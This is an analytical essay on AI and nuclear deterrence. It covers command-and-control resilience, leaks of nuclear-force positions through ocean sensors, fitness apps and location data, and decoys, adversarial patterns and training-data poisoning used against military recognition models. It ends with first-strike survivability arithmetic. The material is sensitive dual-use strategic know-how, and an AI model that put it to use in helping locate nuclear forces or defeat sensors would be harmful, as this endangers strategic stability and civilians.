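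It is less clear how well these communications would hold up in a nuclear war. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, argues that the methods American commanders use to estimate reliability may give them false confidence that they could keep control under nuclear attack. Cortino and Murphy add that the Pentagon is moving these communications onto internet-like networks that it may not have tested for every kind of damage. If five links depend on the same software, one flaw could let an attacker cut all five. Adding AI could also create new targets. If a model that helps officers interpret warnings runs in only one or two data centres, an attacker can look for those buildings.

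Orders given in advance are a stronger protection. Each British missile submarine carries a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. The commander opens it only after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country, and it may contain an order to retaliate. The 83 per cent in the example then drops to zero, because the order is already on board. The letter is also on paper in a safe, so an attacker can't learn its contents by hacking. Britain's deterrent therefore depends unusually little on its leaders surviving.

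Russia's safeguard against losing its leaders in an attack is a Soviet-era system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to retaliate automatically if the leadership appeared to have been killed. Pimpale says it only passes launch authority to officers in a bunker, and cites a retired Soviet general who said that planners considered full automation and rejected it as too risky. Pimpale's version seems better supported. Either way, killing the leaders in Moscow would not reliably prevent retaliation.

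Cortino and Murphy describe the American requirement as "always/never", meaning that the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never be used without that order. Letting more people fire without hearing from the top reduces what an attacker gains by killing the leader, but it increases the risk of a launch that no leader wanted.

### What the attacker could not know

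Winter-Levy points out that testing malware on a rival's nuclear network might look like the start of a first strike, so an attacker would have to practise on a model built from incomplete intelligence. The attacker also could not be sure that it had found every fallback command post, or know what orders the submarines carried.

Confirming the result of a strike would take time too. CNN (2026) reported that Israel was growing optimistic within hours of the strike on Khamenei that he was dead, but confirmation came only early on Sunday, from Iran's state broadcaster. A nuclear attacker would have minutes to learn whether anyone could still order retaliation. A successful strike would also kill the people who could order the surviving submarines not to fire.

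Even a conventional attack on nuclear command and control might bring nuclear retaliation. In 2018 the Trump administration threatened to consider using nuclear weapons if an adversary attacked American command and control (Acton, 2018, *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*).

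## How do civilian and conventional military systems expose nuclear forces by accident?

Much of the public information about nuclear forces comes from records that people made for other reasons. Ocean scientists record submarines along with whales, sailors post their running routes online, and a navy that hunts attack submarines also picks up missile submarines. So far, these leaks have revealed bases, crews and schedules much more often than where a hidden weapon currently is. AI raises the risk mainly because it can search old and scattered records that nobody had time to read.

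### Ocean science and the navies

During the Cold War the US Navy worked closely with American oceanographers and classified many of their results, because charts of the seabed and of water temperature help predict where sound will travel. Mendenhall (2018) argues in *Fluid Foundations* that climate change has since become a powerful motive for placing sensors throughout the sea, and that scientists now openly share the kinds of data navies used to keep secret. Measurements of how the sea's layers mix help both climate researchers who follow ocean currents and sonar operators. In 2014 scientists used satellite data to make a seabed map twice as accurate as the previous one, and anyone can view it on Google Earth.

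Most of these systems expose submarines only indirectly. The international Argo programme, for instance, has about 4,000 drifting floats and publishes their temperature and salinity readings. There is only one float for every 90,000 square kilometres of sea, and few carry microphones. But the data improve the estimate of transmission loss in the sonar equation for anyone who downloads them, including a submarine's own crew.

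Mendenhall expects drones and more sensitive magnetometers to find missile submarines. This seems too optimistic about magnetometers, which have a short range. The argument is stronger near home ports. No navy has many missile submarines or many bases for them, so sensors around the bases and in narrow passages could achieve what Mendenhall calls "functional transparency" well before anyone could search an ocean.

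Civilian networks can also shrink. In 2026 the US National Science Foundation began to dismantle the Ocean Observatories Initiative, a $386 million system of sensors in the Atlantic and Pacific. According to Kaufman (2026), scientists and Congress resisted. The foundation had already removed one array when it announced in its *Update on Ocean Observatories Initiative* that it would stop the dismantling.

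Research hydrophones (underwater microphones) expose submarines directly. *The Navy Is Tracking Some Strange Sounds Coming from the Ocean* (Braga, 2014) describes NEPTUNE, a seabed network off Vancouver Island that puts its recordings on the internet almost live. Scientists use it to study whales and earthquakes, but it also picks up passing submarines. The US and Canadian navies therefore keep a computer in a padlocked cage at the shore station. When they want to protect something, someone at a Canadian base diverts the sound to this computer, sometimes for days. The navies also divert it at random times, so a gap in the public recordings does not prove a submarine was there.

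The navies divert only the frequencies at which ships and submarines make noise, and their staff then go through the recordings by hand. The US Navy told Braga that it keeps less than 5 per cent, and the scientists get the rest back within days. The navy hoped to make similar arrangements with other networks, according to The World (2013). Ten years later, an American network off Oregon was releasing some recordings only after a navy review, according to the Ocean Observatories Initiative's *Update on RCA Broadband Hydrophone Data Availability, File Formats, and Directory Structure* (2023).

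Screening works only if the screeners know what is sensitive. In 2014 a navy oceanographer told Braga that it was very difficult to write an algorithm that could clean the data. A recording that seemed harmless to a listener in 2014 may contain faint tones that a neural network can find now, and nobody can recall copies researchers have already downloaded. The arrangement also protects only the navies that take part in it, so the Russian navy could not count on anyone to remove the sound of its submarines from the same hydrophones' recordings.

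### Internet cables that pick up sound

Fibre-optic cables connected to laser instruments on shore could add many more listening points near the coast. In 2020, Norwegian scientists used a cable off Svalbard to listen to whales 70 to 90 kilometres away, according to Marine Technology News' *Hearing the Light* (2023).

Submarines are much quieter than whales. The same article puts a loud blue whale at more than 180 decibels and modern submarines at 95 to 110. Suppose the cable can detect a 180-decibel whale from 80 kilometres. A 110-decibel submarine is 70 decibels quieter, and under spherical spreading this divides the range by 10^(70/20), or about 3,200:

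80,000 metres / 3,200 ≈ 25 metres

This is probably too pessimistic, because the whales may have been well within the cable's range and software can combine signals from many points along it. But even a range a hundred times longer would be only 2.5 kilometres. Such cables could form a barrier across a narrow passage, as Marine Technology News also expects, but they could not follow a quiet submarine across an ocean. TeleGeography's *Protecting Internet Infrastructure with Submarine Cable Sensing* reports that less than 1 per cent of submarine cables have sensing equipment.

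European scientists are already arguing about who may use the recordings. SUBMERSE, an EU-funded project with sites in Norway, Greece and Portugal, uses cables to study earthquakes, currents and whales. Hannah Mihai, who leads its data management, acknowledges in NORDUnet's *Turning fiber cables into a scientific sensor* that the data may also reveal submarines. SUBMERSE's white paper, *Fibre Optic Sensing Security Architecture* (2025), proposes sending raw recordings to a secure computing centre that security agencies regulate. The agencies could delete data from particular times, frequencies or stretches of cable before the rest became public.

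Acoustic monitoring is hard to do without AI, because one instrument can produce 3 to 7 terabytes of data a day, far more than people can listen to. But AI also creates a new way for secrets to leak. *Beneath the Waves*, from forumNordic, points out that a model trained on military sounds could reveal what those sounds are like, even if the recordings are kept secret.

### What outsiders have found in public data

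In the summer of 2021, American researchers found three large fields of missile silos under construction in China. The Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* credits the James Martin Center, a non-proliferation institute, with finding the first, which had about 119 silos. Decker Eveleth found it by searching commercial satellite images, using the silos at a known training site as a guide. Matt Korda then found a second field of about 110 silos, also using commercial images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field*. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force think tank, publicised the third.

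China's missile silos were easy to see. They stand about 3 kilometres apart, so a field of 110 covers roughly 1,000 square kilometres. Builders put up inflatable domes over the work, each about 4,125 square metres in area according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction*. In an image with four-metre pixels, a dome fills about 260 pixels, while a mobile launcher fills about three. The domes hid the construction underneath, but because they were identical, they linked the two largest fields to the training site.

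China may not have minded the discovery of its silos, which The New York Times' *A 2nd New Nuclear Missile Base for China* (2021) described as "clearly being built to be discovered". The War Zone's *Strategic Command Boss Encourages People To Keep Looking* reported that the head of US Strategic Command encouraged the public to continue searching. The case shows how much a few people can find with commercial images, but the discovery took little protection away from the silos because they do not depend on concealment.

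The French navy's leak was clearly an accident. In January 2025, the newspaper Le Monde reported that more than 450 people had used the fitness app Strava at the country's missile submarine base over ten years, many under their real names (Ukrainska Pravda, *Secret data on submarines accidentally disclosed through Strava jogging app in France*, 2025). At least three sailors had stopped posting runs and started again at about the same times, and the reporters used these shared gaps to work out the probable dates of a patrol (Bernama, 2025).

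Knowing when a submarine left on patrol does not reveal where it is now. If an enemy learns of the departure three days later, a submarine moving at 10 km/h could already be anywhere in about 800,000 square kilometres of sea. A record of many past patrols would be more useful, because the enemy might predict the next departure and have a drone waiting. Sailors' names are also useful, since a spy can approach the sailors or hack their phones.

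The problem continued after Le Monde's first report. In *StravaLeaks*, Bourdon and Schirer located more than 18,000 French military personnel through Strava in 2026. One officer had jogged on the deck of France's aircraft carrier in the Mediterranean. A satellite image from about an hour later showed the ship roughly 6 kilometres from the run, according to Gizmodo's *Strava's Fitness App Exposed the Real-Time Location of a French Aircraft Carrier*. The carrier's aircraft can carry nuclear missiles, although France does not normally keep them on board.

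Other people leak their positions without posting anything. Many phone apps send users' locations to advertising companies, with an ID number for each phone, and brokers sell the data. In 2024 reporters from WIRED, Bayerischer Rundfunk and Netzpolitik.org obtained a broker's free sample with 3.6 billion location points from up to 11 million phones in Germany. Nearly 200 of the phones had been inside Büchel air base, which reportedly stores American nuclear bombs. The data contained no names, but it is easy to connect a phone to a person if it is at the same address every night. Such data would be more dangerous near mobile launchers, because a group of phones that left a garrison together could show which way the convoy had gone.

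The most detailed of these cases is a March 2026 study by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, which used public data to describe how China's missile force stores, tests, guards and moves its warheads. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the study identified weaknesses including highly concentrated storage, outdated computers and a dependence on foreign protective equipment. Chinese military writers rarely use the word "warhead" and prefer euphemisms such as "special equipment", which can mean other things, and China has restricted open sources over the past two years. The institute searched for this information deliberately, but the Chinese side exposed it by accident, as many people published details that seemed harmless on their own.

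### What general-purpose models add

None of the published accounts of these cases credits AI with the discovery. The work required patience, knowledge of missile forces and, for the warheads, very good Chinese. General-purpose AI models now provide much of each.

A keyword search for "warhead" misses a text that uses a euphemism such as "special equipment", but a language model can infer from the context what the equipment is. Suppose an analyst has 100,000 Chinese documents, of which 20 are relevant. Reading each for three minutes would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years. A model that flagged 19 of the 20, and 1 per cent of the others by mistake, would leave about 1,019 documents to check, which would take 51 hours. Fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged documents would be relevant. Checking them all would be too slow for finding moving launchers, but it would work for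 storage sites because they stay in place.

Models can also use the plants, road markings, buildings and shape of the hills in a photograph to estimate where someone took it. This used to take a skilled investigator hours. The estimate is likely to be best in places that people photograph often and much worse in a plain forest, where a launcher crew would prefer to hide. A user can check the estimate against satellite images, but any vehicle in the photograph may have left long before then.

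AI also makes it easier to link personal records, but this produces many coincidental matches. Suppose 100 people run near a base, and each has a 1 in 20 chance of stopping in any given week because of an injury, a holiday or boredom. They form 161,700 possible groups of three, so about 20 groups would stop together each week by chance (161,700 / 20³). If each person is equally likely to start again in any of ten later weeks, only one in a hundred of these groups would also start again together. About every five weeks, then, a group would still look like crew members leaving on patrol and returning together. To be reliable, software would have to match several patrols or know who belongs to which crew.

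Major intelligence services already had linguists, photo analysts and programmers, so AI mostly makes them faster. It gives journalists, smaller states and armed groups abilities they did not have. The Iran-linked user who was building a system to track American ships, for example, depended on a commercial model, and its maker could cut off access. Nobody could have cut off access to a model running on the user's own computers.

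### Looking for one weapon and finding another

Conventional military surveillance exposes nuclear forces more directly than fitness apps do, because it searches the places where nuclear forces operate with better sensors. Attack submarines and missile submarines have similar machinery and may use the same waters, so sonar operators have to detect a submarine before they can tell which kind it is. Britain's Atlantic Net will have this problem in the North Atlantic, as do smaller projects. When Germany and Denmark tested drones after a series of suspected attacks on cables, the German navy said its drone could detect submarines as well as ships, according to Popular Science's *How listening to light waves could prevent subsea cables sabotage*.

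On land, the overlap is greatest in China. Its DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead and uses the same launcher for both. According to The Diplomat's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Rocket Force* (2018), almost all of China's missile bases appeared to control both kinds of forces. Brendan Mulvaney, who directs the China Aerospace Studies Institute, argues that China mixes them on purpose. But there may be a more innocent explanation. Logan's *Making Sense of China's Missile Forces* (2019) describes how China built its nuclear missile force first and added conventional missiles to it later.

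In a war over Taiwan, the United States would have strong reasons to hunt the conventional missiles that threaten its bases and ships. Suppose China had 200 launchers of one type, 50 of them with nuclear warheads, and American forces destroyed 60 without knowing which were which. On average, they would destroy about 15 nuclear launchers, or 30 per cent of the nuclear ones. AI might learn to tell the two kinds apart, for instance because nuclear convoys have more guards. That ability would be equally useful to a commander who wanted to spare the nuclear launchers and one who wanted to destroy them.

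### How a conventional war could turn nuclear

The political scientist Barry Posen developed the theory of this danger in a 1982 article about NATO's northern flank. NATO planned to send attack submarines into the seas north of Norway to sink Soviet attack submarines before they could reach Atlantic convoys. Soviet missile submarines sheltered in the same waters, so NATO would probably have sunk some of them too. Soviet leaders would have seen their deterrent shrink during what NATO regarded as a conventional war, and might have used nuclear weapons before they lost more. Posen called this *inadvertent escalation*, in which a conventional operation unintentionally threatens nuclear forces and the threatened state responds by using nuclear weapons or preparing to. Soviet leaders would have had reason to fear for their missile submarines, because by the mid-1980s American naval strategy did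 call for hunting them.

*Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), by James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, examines entanglement in sensors and communications. *Entanglement* is the overlap of nuclear and conventional forces or sensors, so that action against one affects the other. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect nuclear missiles but also help defend against conventional ones. China might attack the satellites to get its conventional missiles through, and American leaders might think a nuclear attack was coming. Acton also describes a "damage-limitation window", in which a state that expects to lose the sensors it would need to limit the damage from a nuclear attack may feel pressure to act while they still work.

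In *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017), Caitlin Talmadge argued that physical losses only partly explain why China might escalate to nuclear use in a conventional war. Chinese leaders might accept the loss of some nuclear launchers if they believed the United States wanted only to defend Taiwan, but they could see the same losses as the start of a disarming first strike if they thought American aims had grown.

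The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang replied in 2022 that the risk was extremely low, because enough of China's nuclear force would survive accidental attacks. China's arsenal is much larger now, which strengthens Wu's argument. But it also depends on Chinese leaders believing that most of their hidden weapons are still hidden, and better surveillance could weaken that belief before any fighting began.

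### Why the watched side cannot tell accident from intent

A country would struggle to tell whether another navy was looking for its missile submarines or had found them by accident. Passive sensors give off no signal, so a submarine's crew usually does not know that anyone has detected it. If the crew does notice a drone following, it can infer little about the owner's intentions from the drone's behaviour, because a navy has to follow an unknown submarine for a while just to identify it. A government could also change its mind, and recordings that its navy collected to protect cables would be just as useful for attacking missile submarines.

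What leaders conclude therefore depends heavily on what they already believed. Suppose a drone follows a missile submarine for six hours. For illustration, say this happens in 90 per cent of encounters if the other navy is hunting missile submarines, and in 30 per cent if it is only looking for attack submarines. In peacetime, leaders who thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a deliberate hunt would raise it to

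0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 25 per cent

In a war they might start at 50 per cent, and the same encounter would raise that to 75 per cent. The watching navy could try to reassure them by releasing its recordings to show that it turned away after identifying the submarine, but the recordings would also reveal how well its sensors work.

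## Can the side that hides use AI as well?

Yes, the owner of a launcher or submarine can use AI to plan movements, test decoys and produce false radio traffic. How well this protects the weapons depends mainly on whether the attacker can tell real ones from fakes. Large, rich countries can probably keep enough of their weapons hidden, but a small, poor country under constant watch is much less likely to succeed.

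### The hider's tools

| Tool | What it does | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys | Give the attacker more objects to check | Tests of which fakes fool recognition models |
| Camouflage | Hides a launcher or makes it look ordinary | The same tests |
| Tunnels | Block every sensor overhead | Little, except choosing when to leave |
| Radar jamming | Drowns out or falsifies echoes | Faster responses when the radar changes |
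| Irregular movement | Leaves no routine to learn | Random timetables that avoid satellite passes |
| False radio traffic | Buries real messages among fakes | Convincing voices and texts in bulk |
| Quieting a submarine | Shortens sonar range | Early warning of worn machinery |
| Decoy drones at sea | Draw hunters away | Imitation of a submarine's sound and movements |
| Noise | Masks the submarine's own sound | Choice of when and where to make it |
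| Route planning | Avoids likely sensors | Searches through thousands of possible routes |

Some of these ideas are old. Fetter and Sankaran describe a mobile long-range missile that the Soviet Union worked on in the 1980s, whose launcher looked from outside like an ordinary articulated lorry. They think no one could have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of similar lorries on Soviet roads, even with the sharpest satellite images. They also cite an estimate that a model which mistakes only one other vehicle in 10,000 for a launcher could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That implies about a million other vehicles per launcher, which fits a large country with busy roads. The earlier example of a 100,000-vehicle region had about 1,000 per launcher.

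False radio messages can also reveal what the other side knows. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Édouard Maurin (2026) recounts how, in a Ukrainian command post in January 2025, he pretended over the radio to be calling from a trench that Russian troops might already have taken. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out to check. A missile force could make fake calls from an empty wood and watch whether drones turned up. Fetter and Sankaran think it would be fairly simple and cheap to set up hundreds of fake transmitters for each real one, with generative AI supplying the messages.

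People find it hard to move irregularly because they fall into habits without noticing. A computer can choose at random both the road and a departure time in the gaps between satellite passes. An attacker whose model had learned that launchers turn north four times out of five would then be right only half the time.

### How much decoys help

Suppose each launcher has nine decoys and the attacker cannot tell them apart. It has to strike ten objects for each real launcher. Now suppose AI rejects 90 per cent of the decoys and keeps 95 per cent of the launchers. The number of objects to strike for each launcher falls to

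0.95 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.85

but 5 per cent of the launchers escape. With 20 launchers, the attacker would strike 37 objects instead of 200, and the chance that the AI had kept all 20 launchers on the list would be only 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

| Case (illustrative) | Objects to strike per launcher | Launchers that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 9 decoys, no way to tell them apart | 10 | none |
| 9 decoys, AI rejects 90% | 1.85 | 5% |
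| 18 decoys, same AI | 2.75 | 5% |
| 9 better decoys, AI rejects 50% | 5.45 | 5% |
| 9 decoys, disguised launchers, AI keeps only 70% of them | 1.6 | 30% |
| 9 decoys, cautious AI that rejects 60% and keeps 99% of launchers | 4.6 | 1% |

Improving the decoys protects the launchers much more than adding decoys does. Disguising the launchers protects them even more, although it shortens the attacker's list. The attacker can lower its threshold to catch more launchers, as in the last row, but then has to strike more decoys.

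Decoys also interrupt tracking. Suppose an attacker has followed a launcher perfectly until it drives into a tunnel with nine decoys inside, and ten vehicles later leave by different exits. The attacker's chance of picking the launcher is back to 10 per cent. If the AI from the example then labels one vehicle a launcher, the chance that the label is correct is 0.95 / 1.85, or about 51 per cent.

### Misleading recognition models

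Changes to a picture that a person would not notice can make a recognition model misread it. According to Fetter and Sankaran, changes designed against one model often work against others, so a hider would not need a copy of the attacker's software. Defences against such changes have a poor record. In 2020, researchers defeated 13 recently proposed ones, though neither side has found a method that always works.

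These results come mostly from digital images. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, tested the idea outdoors by using a drone to film a jeep with printed patterns on it. The patterns had cut detection almost to zero in digital tests, but outdoors they stopped working once the drone was more than about 30 metres up, because the camera could no longer pick out the details. Against a distant sensor, a pattern might have to be as big as a football field, which is too large for a truck.

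Zhang and colleagues also estimated that even if a trick worked on 99 per cent of video frames, the model would still detect the jeep every 3.3 seconds. That assumes errors in successive frames are independent, which is unlikely because the frames are nearly identical. But the outdoor result is convincing, since the hider had complete knowledge of the models.

Models can also fail without any such trick. Fetter and Sankaran describe a US Air Force program that had learned to recognise a single missile from a slanting angle. Given data on several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time but reported a success rate of 90 per cent. A hider could cause similar failures by using vehicles and formations that the attacker has never photographed.

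Corrupting the training data means getting false examples into the data a model learns from. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) argues that armed forces' growing reliance on AI analysis makes this a military strategy. A hider has some influence over this data without hacking anything, because it chooses which vehicles to show in parades and exercises. If some of those vehicles are fakes, the attacker's model may learn to look for the wrong thing.

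China is already preparing for this kind of contest. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes Chinese troops practising how to change the way vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, feed an opponent bad data and swamp its computers with noise. These accounts of training do not show how well the methods would work against American systems.

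### Hiding a submarine

Quieting is still the best protection at sea. AI can help maintain it, for instance by monitoring a submarine's pumps and warning the crew before a worn part gets loud.

Added noise can also help hide a submarine. In the earlier sonar example, 10 more decibels of background noise would cut the detection range from 1 kilometre to about 320 metres, and the area the sonar covers to a tenth. But a sonar with many microphones can partly filter out noise from a single direction, and sudden noise in an empty sea suggests that someone is hiding something there. The method suits a bastion better, because opponents already know where it is.

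A decoy drone needs little power to imitate the sound of a quiet submarine, because a source level of 110 decibels corresponds to less than a millionth of a watt. Imitating the echo of a hull more than 100 metres long, or its magnetic field, is harder. Fetter and Sankaran suggest releasing hundreds or thousands of cheap magnetic decoys for each missile submarine, some copying its field and others producing stronger, changing ones. Decoys would help most when a hunter is already close. If a drone is following a submarine and three decoys it can't tell from the submarine split off in different directions, the drone's chance of following the right contact falls to 25 per cent.

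A submarine's crew can plan its route with the same ocean models that the hunters use. A computer can divide the sea into squares, estimate the chance of detection in each and add up the risk along many possible routes. Suppose the direct route takes five days with a 2 per cent chance of detection each day, and a detour takes eight days at 0.5 per cent. The total risk is 9.6 per cent on the direct route (1 − 0.98⁵) and 3.9 per cent on the detour (1 − 0.995⁸). The hunters can run the same calculation and wait on the detour, so the captain should choose at random among several good routes. The accuracy of the estimates also depends on how well the crew knows where the sensors are.

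### Geist's "fog of war machines"

The best-known argument that AI can help the hider comes from Edward Geist, a RAND researcher. In 2019 Geist and a co-author, Blumenthal, argued in War on the Rocks that AI could make possible "fog of war machines", automated planners of deception that would leave an opponent with plenty of data but little reliable knowledge. They expected software for detecting fakes to help little, because it needs genuine examples for comparison, which a hider would withhold. The hider could even make its real radio traffic look fake.

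Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) argues that total awareness is unattainable because of the limits of reasoning under uncertainty, according to a review by Karadeniz (2025). Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist's view with that of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who think superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming strike. Geist thinks AI may instead improve deception enough for nuclear deterrence to hold.

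More data may not help an attacker find a launcher hidden among good decoys. Suppose one vehicle in ten is the launcher, the other nine are decoys, and the launcher passes the attacker's test 95 per cent of the time. If a decoy passes only 10 per cent of the time, two independent looks that both indicate a launcher raise the chance that a vehicle is the launcher from 10 to 91 per cent. If a decoy passes 90 per cent of the time, ten such looks raise it only to 16 per cent, because most pictures of a decoy also look like a launcher.

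RAND's 2026 report on AI in future warfare reaches a similar conclusion about hiding and finding, but Geist is one of its seven authors, so it is not independent support for the book. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won*, the report predicts that the fog of war will persist and may thicken. Software could coordinate swarms of decoys, generate fake radio traffic, time movements to gaps in satellite coverage and reveal a few real forces to add to the confusion. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) quotes the report's overall advice that the US military should look for ways to use AI that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience".

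ScienceBlog says the report also relies on the computer science result that combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", which means that no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. For example, there are 3.6 million ways to match just ten vehicles to ten new sightings. This argument is weak on its own, because software often finds good enough answers to problems that are hard in the worst case. The report's stronger argument is that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have.

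In an interview broadcast by WWNO (2023), Geist called deception the key development to worry about. When asked whether someone could use AI to trick the United States and Russia into believing that they were attacking each other, Geist said this remains quite difficult, partly because of how both countries confirm an attack.

### The price of tracking and of hiding

Fetter and Sankaran weigh these countermeasures against the cost of watching launchers almost continuously. They start from a 2007 study by the US Congressional Budget Office. The most capable radar system in that study had 21 satellites and would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, plus about as much to run for 20 years. It could have imaged a given place at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising that to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites, at roughly $1 billion for each additional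 one.

Small radar satellites now cost $5–10 million each, but each covers about a hundredth as much ground per orbit as a large one. Very roughly, 8,800 of them could replace the 88 large ones, for $44–88 billion. The United States could afford that, and Fetter and Sankaran accept that hundreds or thousands of small satellites could provide persistent coverage. They still expect a capable opponent to defeat tracking through camouflage, concealment and deception. They are less sure that leaders would trust these methods enough not to build more weapons.

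Hiding can be much cheaper than tracking, at least at first. Maurin, who runs a company that develops decoys, writes that Russia's unarmed decoy drones cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. But Ukraine responded with interceptor drones that cost about $2,500, so shooting down a decoy can now cost less than making one. Maurin also says the effect of decoys on automated recognition is still a hypothesis.

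A decoy missile launcher would cost more than a foam drone because it might have to withstand months of observation by software that learns routines, while the drone has to be convincing for only a few hours. The software would soon detect a fake launcher that no fuel truck ever visits and that leaves no tracks in the mud. To make the decoy convincing, its owner would need drivers, guards and escort vehicles, which poorer states may not be able to spare.

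### Where hiding can fail

Several kinds of sensor are harder to fool than one. If a decoy fools a camera, a radar and a radio receiver half the time each, independently, it fools all three only 12.5 per cent of the time, so only about one of nine decoys would pass as a launcher. As in the earlier two-sensor example, an attacker who requires all the sensors to agree also misses some real launchers. At 95 per cent recall each, all three detect only 86 per cent of them. Zhang and colleagues recommend combining sensors but warn against using a simple majority vote. They cite the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, when two of its three kinds of sensor failed to identify her correctly.

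A countermeasure may also work only until the other side notices it. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tests, one cut a radar model's score from 57 to 32 per cent, but retraining the model brought it back to 56. The hider would probably never learn of the retraining, since an intelligence agency has good reason to keep it secret, and so a country could rely on a decoy for years after it had stopped working.

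The attacker has a similar problem, because a model's output doesn't show which launchers it has missed. Fetter and Sankaran add that states may not use all their countermeasures in peacetime exercises, so the attacker could face some of them for the first time in a war. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles that broke up in flight confused the American Patriot defence system, which needed eleven software changes before it worked against them. A nuclear attacker would have no time to make such changes. This uncertainty hurts the attacker more than the side that hides, because the attacker has to find nearly every weapon.

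The hider's advantage shrinks when a country has few launchers and few places to put them. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre expects AI to make it harder for armed forces to hide, and concludes that they will need camouflage and decoys more. North Korea would struggle to develop the most advanced countermeasures alone. Fetter and Sankaran think Russia or China might help it fool American models, but North Korean crews would have no safe way to test these countermeasures against American sensors before a war.

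## Would better tracking make a disarming first strike possible?

Better tracking could make a disarming first strike possible against a small nuclear force, or against a larger one caught in its garrisons and ports. Against a large force on alert, it would mostly reduce the number of weapons that survive, and those could still destroy many cities. Some writers think a big enough lead in AI would change this. They and others disagree mainly about how fast a country could turn better research into working hardware.

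### From tracking to survivors

Take 100 mobile launchers, and suppose an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. On average, five survive. If the failures are independent, the chance that none survives is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6 per cent

The attacker would need to succeed 99.3 per cent of the time against each launcher to have an even chance of destroying all 100. It would need to succeed 99.9 per cent of the time to have a 90 per cent chance.

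If failures are independent, the attacker knows roughly what to expect, because between two and nine launchers survive about 93 per cent of the time. Shared failures make the outcome much less predictable. Jamming might blind a whole satellite constellation, or a recognition model might fail on a new camouflage net that every crew has just received. Suppose that nine times out of ten everything works and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. The tenth time, a shared failure lowers that chance to 59 per cent, though the average is still 95 per cent.

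| Failures (illustrative) | Average survivors | Chance that none survives | Chance that more than ten survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 | 0.6% | 1% |
| Partly shared | 5 | 33% | 10% |
| Completely shared | 5 | 95% | 5% (all 100 survive) |

Shared failures make complete success much more likely, but they also raise the chance of disaster. In the second row, the attacker has a one in three chance of destroying everything and a one in ten chance of facing about 41 launchers. The attacker may not know these odds.

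### Everything at once

An attacker has to know where all the launchers are at the same time. Suppose there are 100 launchers, and the attacker can follow each one for 19 hours on average before losing it, then needs an hour to find it again. It would know where any one launcher is 95 per cent of the time, but where all 100 are only 0.6 per cent of the time. These periods would occur about once every 32 hours and last 11 minutes on average. Missiles from a nearby submarine take 10 to 14 minutes to arrive, so the attacker would usually lose track of at least one launcher before they landed.

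The missiles also have to land at nearly the same time, because the first explosions would warn the forces not yet hit. Land-based missiles take about half an hour to fly between continents, so the attacker would have to fire them before missiles with shorter flight times, which gives early-warning satellites more time to detect the attack.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six things an attacker must do together: prevent launch on warning; destroy the submarines, the mobile launchers and the silos; intercept whatever is left; and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. The mobile launchers may be the easiest of these to deal with in a surprise attack. In a longer article, Pimpale points out that Russia and China keep them in garrisons in peacetime, where an attacker doesn't need to track them. Only a few submarines at sea would then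 be in unknown locations. This makes a surprise attack the most practical kind of disarming strike, but the defender can greatly improve its chances by sending the launchers out in a crisis.

### Wu's model of China's survival

China's arsenal is the best test case because it has long been small enough for an attacker to consider destroying. *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020) uses a simplified model of a nuclear exchange to estimate China's ability to retaliate against the Soviet Union in 1984 and the United States in 2000 and 2010. Such calculations depend on the accuracy of the attacker's warheads, the hardness of the silos, the reliability of the surviving missiles and the probability that surveillance detects each launcher. In Wu's model, China moves its launchers to underground sites in a crisis, and the attacker has several chances to detect them.

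Wu found that Chinese retaliation was "far from assured" and concluded that China sets a very low bar for effective deterrence. An earlier article by Wu, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, calls the principle "first strike uncertainty", meaning that an attacker must doubt it can destroy every weapon, and the doubt must be large enough to deter it. The Belfer Center's *Merits of Uncertainty*, a summary of a seminar by Wu, adds that China put political control of its weapons ahead of their survival.

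China's force has grown a great deal since then. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Logan, 2021) cites Pentagon estimates of about 60 intercontinental missiles in 2011 and 100 in 2020. *The Challenge of a Rising, Nuclear-Armed China* (Ellis, 2025) reports that the Pentagon's figure was around 400 by late 2025. Much of the growth comes from the new silos.

CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* applies Wu's model to China's forces in 2025 and to a hypothetical force in 2035. It finds that no Chinese silo would currently be expected to survive an American strike. Even if China filled its new silo fields with armed missiles over the next decade, only two or three silos would survive. Very few mobile launchers would survive an attack in peacetime. If they were on high alert in the 2030s, at most 22 would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads in total.

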